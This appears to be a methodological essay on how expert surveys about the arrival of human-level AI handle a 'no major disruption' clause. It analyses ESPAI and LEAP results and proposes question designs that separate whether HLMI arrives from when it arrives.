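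The published HLMI curve flattens after 2047, which lowers the disruption hazard needed for 2023. If the arrival hazard drops to 1.45% a year in late 2047, as in the earlier example, the gap requires a disruption hazard of about 2.3% a year, or an 88% chance of disruption over the 93 years. The earlier figure for the same gap was lower, at nearly 40%, because it counted only disruptions that stop HLMI that would otherwise have arrived by 2116. The 88% also includes disruptions that come after HLMI, or in futures where HLMI would not have arrived by then anyway.

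A chance of about 40% would be enough if all the disruptions came soon after the survey. But the early parts of the two curves would still differ. The unconditional chance of HLMI would reach 10% by late 2029 and 20% in 2037, while the FAOL group gave 10% for 2037 and 20% for 2051.

The early dates are also hard to explain with a constant hazard. A hazard of 2.86% a year would delay the 10% date for HLMI by two or three months, but the actual difference is ten years, which would require a hazard of about 25% a year. The 20% dates, 2031 and 2051, would require about 11% a year. No constant hazard fits all three points on the curve, and hardly anyone thinks disruption is as likely as the earliest point requires.

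The raw answers allow a test that doesn't assume any hazard. Adamczewski reports that in the fixed-years format, respondents gave HLMI an average 18.3% chance within 10 years and FAOL an average 6.0% chance. Multiplying the conditional chance by the chance of no disruption gives the lowest possible unconditional chance, so disruption could lower 18.3% to 6.0% only if the chance of a major disruption within ten years were at least 67%. (If people who expect HLMI soon also expect more disruption, the 67% applies to an average that gives their views more weight.) Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are among the most pessimistic forecasters of disruption, estimated about a 62% chance of derailment over 20 years, including derailment by regulation.

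So expected disruption could explain only a small part of the 69-year gap. With a disruption hazard of 0.5% a year, the missing clause would make the FAOL date about two years later, and with 2%, about 14 years later.

The comparison doesn't show that the HLMI group applied the clause, either. Even if everyone in that group had ignored it, the definitions and the preceding questions could have produced the whole difference.

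### The same clause in two formats

Both formats of the HLMI question include the clause, yet one put the 50% date 17 years away and the other 34.

The condition was the same for both numbers, so disruption explains none of the difference between them. If a reader saw only the numbers and attributed the difference to a disruption clause, the constant-hazard formula would give a terminal disruption hazard of about 3.4% a year, or a 69% chance over 34 years. Inferring people's beliefs about disruption from the gap between two survey dates can produce an error this large.

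The format has a similar effect on questions without the clause. For the job of retail salesperson, Adamczewski found that the median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues think the difference between the HLMI and FAOL dates may itself be a framing effect. This difference is the larger of the two, since FAOL is nearly four times as far away as HLMI.

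### What "never" answers suggest

A respondent who ignores the clause and expects a catastrophe to end science should sometimes answer "never". Of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, two ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%.

If these answers reflect beliefs about whether HLMI will ever exist, about 12% of respondents think the chance is between 50% and 90%, and 4% think it is below 50%. The remaining five in six think it is 90% or more.

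We can't tell from the survey whether the 28 people doubted HLMI itself or ignored the clause and were thinking of a nuclear war. An older poll suggests that doubts about the technology are the usual reason. The organizers of AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, asked participants when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The question had no disruption clause. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% (50 of 123) chose "never". On a question about when scientists would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, 14% chose "never".

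A catastrophe that ended science would prevent both achievements, so people who had one in mind should have answered "never" to both questions. Fear of catastrophe can therefore explain at most about 14 of the 41 percentage points, even if nobody doubted that brain science would succeed. (The number of voters varied between questions, so this is approximate.)

Anyone who ignored the clause and saw more than a 10% chance of a disaster that would permanently stop HLMI could not consistently have named a year for 90%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, when told to assume that HLMI would exist, gave an average chance of 18% that its long-run impact would be an existential catastrophe. Most of them still named a year. They may have applied the clause, or they may have thought that HLMI was the only serious threat and that nothing would end science before it.

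Very few ESPAI respondents typed "never" into the form. Each such answer was counted as 100 million years in the analysis, but the average for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. If that average includes the replacements, at most four of the roughly 860 people who answered in this format can have typed "never". On the same assumption, the FAOL average of about a million years allows for at most four of roughly 390 people.

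The answers for 90% are further evidence against terminal disruption as the cause of the FAOL gap. At a hazard of 2.86% a year, HLMI has only a 50% chance of ever arriving, so a respondent with that view would have no date to give for 90%. The median FAOL respondent gave 100 years. Some people may have typed a large number to mean "never". Others may have skipped the question, but AI Impacts reports that 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that the response rate was at least 90% for every such question.

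Respondents are probably more likely to express doubt when a survey gives them a "never" box than when it gives them an empty field. One in six of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for the 90% probability, while about one in 200 ESPAI respondents typed it. The surveys' populations and definitions also differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

### Experiments on conditional judgment

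Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the Provenance of Judgments of Conditional Probability*, tested whether people judge a conditional probability by dividing one probability by another, as in the definition. Participants saw brief scenes of simple shapes and estimated several probabilities. Their direct estimates of conditional probabilities did not match the ratios of their other estimates, and were closer to the truth than those ratios.

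This is mildly encouraging for the ESPAI. Respondents can probably judge the chance of HLMI in a world without disruption, even if they haven't worked out how likely a disruption is. But the experiment's participants had just seen the scenes they were judging, and nobody has seen a sample of futures. The experiment therefore shows only that people can handle this kind of question when they have good information.

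People often confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (Eddy, 1982) describes a patient who had a 1% chance of breast cancer before an X-ray came back positive. The X-ray is positive in about 80% of cancers and 10% of harmless lumps. Her chance of cancer is now about 8%, but 95 of 100 doctors put it near 75%, apparently because they mistook the chance of a positive X-ray given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive X-ray.

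An ESPAI respondent who made this mistake would report the probability that science has been undisrupted, given that HLMI has arrived. In the running example, with disruptions at 0.5% a year, that probability is 97% after 10 years, 95% after 20 and 89% after 40. The median answers are far lower, at 10%, 30% and 50%, and they rise over time while that probability falls, so the mistake can't be common.

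A more serious possibility is that people leave out disruptions whether or not a clause asks them to. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their honours theses. The average realistic prediction was 34 days, and the average prediction if everything went as well as possible was 27 days. The students took more than 55 days on average. Their realistic predictions were close to their best-case ones, although the realistic question didn't tell them to assume that everything would go well.

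If AI researchers forecast in the same way, adding the clause would change little, and dates from questions without it, such as the FAOL date, would be too early for the same reason as the HLMI date. However, Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. Most ESPAI respondents are not building HLMI themselves, so they may be less prone to this underestimation than the students.

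Mentioning a cause can also make people take it into account. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a 1982 study in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together, though the combination cannot be more likely. The first group had presumably given too little weight to an invasion of Poland as a possible cause of a break.

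The FAOL question did not mention wars or depressions, so by analogy respondents probably gave them too little weight. The analogy is loose, because a break in relations is hard to imagine without a cause, while slow progress in AI needs no special explanation.

One result from the ESPAI fits the idea that HLMI respondents left disruptions out. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they began working in it, then extrapolated that pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This method makes no allowance for disasters, and its result is close to the 24 years that the HLMI group gave. The HLMI respondents may have left out disasters because of the clause, or because they were extrapolating from experience and never considered them.

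### An experiment that would settle it

A survey team could test directly whether respondents apply the condition by randomizing the clause. One group would see the HLMI question as it stands, a second would see it without the clause, and a third would see it with an instruction to include wars, pandemics, depressions and anything else that might interrupt research. After giving their forecasts, all respondents would estimate the chance of a major disruption over the same period, so that this estimate could not influence the forecast.

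If the second group gave lower probabilities than the first, the clause would be working. If only the third group gave lower probabilities, people would be leaving disruptions out by default, and readers could treat a forecast without a clause as conditional. Identical answers from all three groups would be harder to interpret, but the estimates of disruption would help. A respondent who sees a 30% chance of major disruption and gives the same forecast under every instruction has probably ignored the instruction.

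Randomizing the clause on the FAOL question as well would show how much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers the clause explains. The average answers for 20 years ahead were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, and about 30 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Measuring the ordinary effect of the clause takes many more respondents. A terminal disruption hazard of 0.5% a year would lower the average 40-year HLMI forecast by four or five percentage points. Individual answers to that question have a standard deviation of roughly 33 points, so a team would need about 850 people per group to detect this effect reliably. About 857 people answered the fixed-years HLMI question in 2023, and splitting them into two equal groups would reliably reveal only differences of six points or more.

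The ESPAI has included similar experiments. In 2023, half the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example about bias, and Grace and colleagues found that it made no difference. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could also run the test. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel as a monthly survey of scientists, industry leaders, economists and strong forecasters. The panel's eighth wave already asked about AI timelines.

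### Whether readers keep the condition

Even if every respondent applied the clause, readers would still need to know about it. The journal abstract by Grace and colleagues states the condition with the HLMI dates. The next sentence correctly omits it from the FAOL dates but introduces them with "however", so a reader could easily think the two forecasts differ only in that one is about tasks and the other about occupations.

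Later in the same paper, Grace and colleagues list the 2047 median beside forecasts of 2031 from Metaculus and 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, without repeating the condition. PYMNTS wrote its headline about an arrival "by 2047" in the month the journal published the paper, when the abstract, which includes the condition, was publicly available.

Careful readers also drop the disruption clause. Adamczewski wrote model sentences for summarizing the survey accurately. They give the range of the forecast, and his longer version describes the disagreement among experts, but none mentions disruption. He also found evidence that the HLMI date gets far more coverage than the FAOL date, so most people hear the date that was forecast under the clause, usually without being told about the clause.

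*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also omits the condition when it cites the 2047 median, which it compares with prediction markets and computing-based models whose central estimates fall in the 2030s. If those markets have no disruption clause, making the survey's forecast unconditional too would move its median later, so researchers and markets would be slightly further apart than they appear in the review.

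## Question designs that separate whether from when

Instead of using a disruption clause, survey teams can ask whether the event will happen by some distant date, and then ask when, assuming it does. Respondents allow for wars, bans and technical failure in the "whether" answer, so nobody has to decide what counts as a major disruption. Multiplying the two answers gives an unconditional forecast.

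Multiplication is exact here, unlike for the disruption clause. If HLMI never exists, its chance of existing by 2047 is zero, so there is nothing to add to the product.

### The LEAP question on AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used this design in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor. HLMI is harder to achieve because it must be cheaper than people and also cover physical tasks.

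The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

| Year | Chance by then, if most panelists agree before 2100 | Unconditional chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 80% × 62.5% = 50%. This is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. A curve that flattens as it rises would put it a year or so earlier.

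The 2050 date is as easy to misquote as the ESPAI's 2047. The institute's own heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", though the text below it states the condition. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it will ever occur, with a median date of 2047 if it does, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is about 40%.

The "when" answer also depends on the cutoff. Suppose a respondent sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 80% by 2100 and 90% by 2200. If the cutoff is 2100, she should answer 80% to "whether" and 50% to "by 2050, if it happens before the cutoff". If the cutoff is 2200, she should answer 90% and about 44%. Multiplying her two answers gives 40% either way, so the products are the right figures to compare between surveys.

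They also suit the summary format Adamczewski recommends, which gives one date by which the event is unlikely and another by which it is probable. For LEAP, that would be a 20% chance by 2039 and an 80% chance by 2100.

### Medians from different people

The conversion above multiplies one group median by another, and the result may not be the median of what individual experts believe. The table gives an example with three imaginary experts.

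| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median expert believes 24%. The two figures would match if Expert B had the middle answer in both columns. With other answers, the product could be too low.

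The 20%, 40% and 60% in the LEAP table are approximate because LEAP's experts disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

The Forecasting Research Institute can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median. It did something similar in LEAP's ninth wave, when it asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes, then reported the median ratio.

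### What the missing 20% contains

The median expert's remaining 20% covers every future in which most panelists don't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A war or pandemic might end the research, or governments might ban it. AGI might be impossible, or arrive in 2105. AGI might also exist before 2100, but with half the panel denying that it does.

Someone who fears a nuclear war and someone who doubts the technology can therefore give the same 80%. The figure is still a valid unconditional forecast, but readers can't tell from it how much of the doubt is about disruption.

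Disagreement over the definition of AGI could explain a noticeable share. A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text. The institute has also planned its monthly surveys only through 2028, so for later dates respondents had to imagine what a future panel would think.

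### Forecasting a panel's opinion

Asking about the panel's opinion had already caused trouble in LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. On average, they estimated that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

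In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to choose slow progress should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

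The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. The survey team asked for the share, but described the answers in a footnote as the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice, and in the main text as the chance of rapid progress. If the team could confuse these quantities, respondents probably did too, and one superforecaster who took part admitted that he had.

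By early December, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the votes can be counted. They also said the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal called this a fair point. But the correction doesn't tell us what respondents had in mind, so the 23% is still hard to interpret.

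Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the report's researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the best match. The ESPAI similarly lacks a "never" box, so a sceptic cannot give a plain answer in either case.

The wave 8 question on AGI is better, because respondents gave the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't. But the event is a panel's verdict, which could be wrong. Suppose a respondent believes AGI has an 87.5% chance of existing before 2100, and that the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI exists. She should answer 0.875 × 90% + 0.125 × 10% = 80%. The same doubt about the panel raises the answer when the event is unlikely. In titotal's example, a respondent who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance of error should give a 28%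 chance that the panel will choose "rapid".

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, made another complaint about a LEAP summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It argued that the institute's post about a different "when" question had lost the nuance of the full report. The company has a commercial interest in how people view its forecasters, but it is easy to leave a condition out of a short post.

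### Other ways to leave room for "never"

A "never" box is the simplest addition to a question that asks for years, but it is less informative than a "whether" question because it gives only an upper limit on the chance that HLMI ever arrives.

Survey teams can also ask for probabilities by fixed dates and let respondents leave some probability beyond the last date. Good Judgment's superforecasters did this in 2022, giving AGI a 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, according to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The remaining 40% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival. These figures are already unconditional, so they need no conversion, but analysts need to fit a curve that can level off below 100%, which the gamma curves in the ESPAI can't do.

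Splitting the questions can mislead readers who see only one of them. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of February 2046 for the last human's death if an AI catastrophe wiped out humanity before 2300. The date is alarming on its own, but forecasters on another question gave only a 2% chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

A third option is to ask separately about catastrophe. In a November 2020 LessWrong poll, readers estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe before anyone builds AGI. The organizers told them to leave out events that would only delay AGI, and asked separately about an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. One reader gave 1% for catastrophe and 70% for an AI winter. For that reader, a clause excluding only existential catastrophes would barely change the forecast, but one that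 also excluded AI winters would rule out most futures.

The order of events matters in such a question. For example, in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters about extinction in the years after AGI arrives, and they gave it a 2% chance. That figure excludes catastrophes before AGI, so it cannot help turn a conditional forecast of AGI's arrival date into an unconditional one.

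LEAP's ninth wave shows how to ask about the link between AI progress and risk. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A team that also asked for AGI arrival dates in each scenario could convert the forecasts separately for each one, without assuming that risk is independent of the speed of progress. The team would still have to ask whether the catastrophe comes before or after AGI.

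In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked separately whether and when an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts put the chance of this happening by the end of 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Both groups gave even odds that it would happen by 2035 if it happened at all. Multiplying the medians gives about a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters, so the groups' unconditional forecasts differ even though they gave the same conditional date.

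### Scoring the answers

One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A question with a disruption clause can also go unscored, because the organizers have to void it if a major disruption happens before 2047. Metaculus already records annulled questions separately from resolved ones, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). With a disruption hazard of 0.5% a year, the 2047 question would have about an 11% chance of being voided.

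Organizers can therefore test a conditional forecast only if no disruption occurs. Two people with the same view of AI would get the same score even if one thought a world war nearly certain and the other thought it impossible. Their scores would not show which of them better understood the risk of disruption, which anyone making an unconditional forecast needs to know.

If the condition isn't defined, forecasters can dispute whether it was met. Suppose a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips in 2036, and HLMI doesn't exist in 2047. Forecasters who had given HLMI a 90% chance of existing by then would want the question voided, and those who had given it 10% would want it to count. The ESPAI's wording wouldn't settle the argument. If the condition were "no disruption before HLMI arrives", they could also argue about when the disruption began. If a blockade started in 2036, HLMI arrived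 in 2037 and open war broke out in 2038, the condition would be met only if the disruption began with the war rather than the blockade.

The AI Futures Project gives its 2026 timelines "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Since OpenAI paused some of its training this year, a strict judge could say the condition has already failed. A lenient judge could ignore short pauses, but would have to decide how long a pause must be to count.

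Precise criteria can prevent such arguments. In LEAP's ninth wave, panelists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided this did not count because the models were already public.

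The "when" half of LEAP's AGI question has its own scoring problem. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, the conditional 25% for 2039 cannot be scored yet, because AGI could still arrive before 2100 and meet the condition. Scoring forecasts only if AGI has already arrived would favour people who gave early dates. The unconditional 20% can be scored as soon as 2039 ends.

Organizers can score an unconditional question in any future where someone is left to do it. If a war stopped AI research for a century, the answer to "Will HLMI exist by 2100?" would be no. After human extinction, nobody could score the question, so a forecaster who correctly expects extinction can never get credit.

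Even so, organizers will have to wait decades for the outcomes that matter most. Experts have no track record on AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, so their accuracy on shorter-term forecasts has to serve as a substitute. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

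LEAP's questions about AI benchmarks give results sooner. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to reach 14% accuracy in 2026 on a set of hard programming tasks. Models soon outpaced most forecasters' expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Such results test forecasters' views about the speed of AI, but not about war or economic depression. Survey teams should therefore also include some near-term questions about disruption, such as whether world production of advanced chips will fall by half in any year before 2030.

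### A recommended set of questions

The sample wording below combines these designs for HLMI. A survey would give the full definition of HLMI first.

| Purpose | Sample wording | When organizers can score it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether | "What is the probability that HLMI will exist by the end of 2100? Allow for anything that could prevent or delay it, including wars, pandemics, depressions, bans and technical failure." | When HLMI arrives or 2100 ends |
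| 2. When | "Suppose HLMI will exist by the end of 2100. What is the probability that it will exist by the end of 2035? Of 2050? Of 2075?" | After each date, once multiplied by answer 1 |
| 3. Why not | "Suppose HLMI does not exist by the end of 2100. How likely is each of these to be the main reason: technical difficulty, a disaster, a deliberate ban or pause, something else?" | Only if HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2100, and then by judgment |
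| 4. Disruption | "What is the probability that, before the end of 2050, world research spending after inflation will have stayed at least 20% below its earlier peak for three years in a row?" | By the end of 2050 |
| 5. HLMI with and without disruption | "What is the probability that HLMI will exist by the end of 2050 if that fall in spending does not happen? And if it does?" | At the end of 2050, for whichever case occurred |

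The 20% threshold is arbitrary, and a chip war might delay HLMI for years without reaching it. But anyone with the spending figures can tell whether the event has happened. One of the two answers to question 5 will always count, so a disruption no longer voids the forecast.

Questions 4 and 5 also provide a check on the first two. Suppose a respondent answers 80% to question 1 and 50% for 2050 in question 2, which implies a 40% chance of HLMI by 2050. If she then gives a 15% chance of disruption, and a chance of HLMI by 2050 of 44% without disruption and 20% with it, the law of total probability gives 0.85 × 44% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 40%. An online form could show her both results and let her revise her answers if they differed.

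Inconsistent answers are likely. One reader of the LessWrong poll noticed that three of his answers implied 48% for a fourth question, where his instinct was 41%. Another reader suggested adjusting all four answers until they were consistent, rather than replacing the last one with the calculated value, because the order of the questions is arbitrary.

If a panel will vote on whether HLMI exists, the organizers should follow titotal's suggestion and ask respondents separately for their own view and for how they expect the panel to vote.

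The drawback of the full set is that it requires 11 answers, while the ESPAI's HLMI question requires three. One of the LEAP report's researchers, replying to Bouchard, warned that long surveys produce worse answers. A team could ask everyone questions 1 and 2, which takes four answers, and give the other questions to a random subset. Questions 4 and 5 should go to the same people so that the team can combine their answers.

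A survey team with room for only three answers could ask for the probability of HLMI by 2035, 2050 and 2100, and tell respondents to allow for everything, including disruptions. This takes no more space than the current question and gives unconditional probabilities directly, but it doesn't show why a respondent doubts that HLMI will arrive.

Dropping the clause would also break the comparison with ESPAI results going back to 2016. AI Impacts could keep the old wording for a random half of respondents for a survey or two. The difference between the halves would show how much of any change in the dates came from the new wording.
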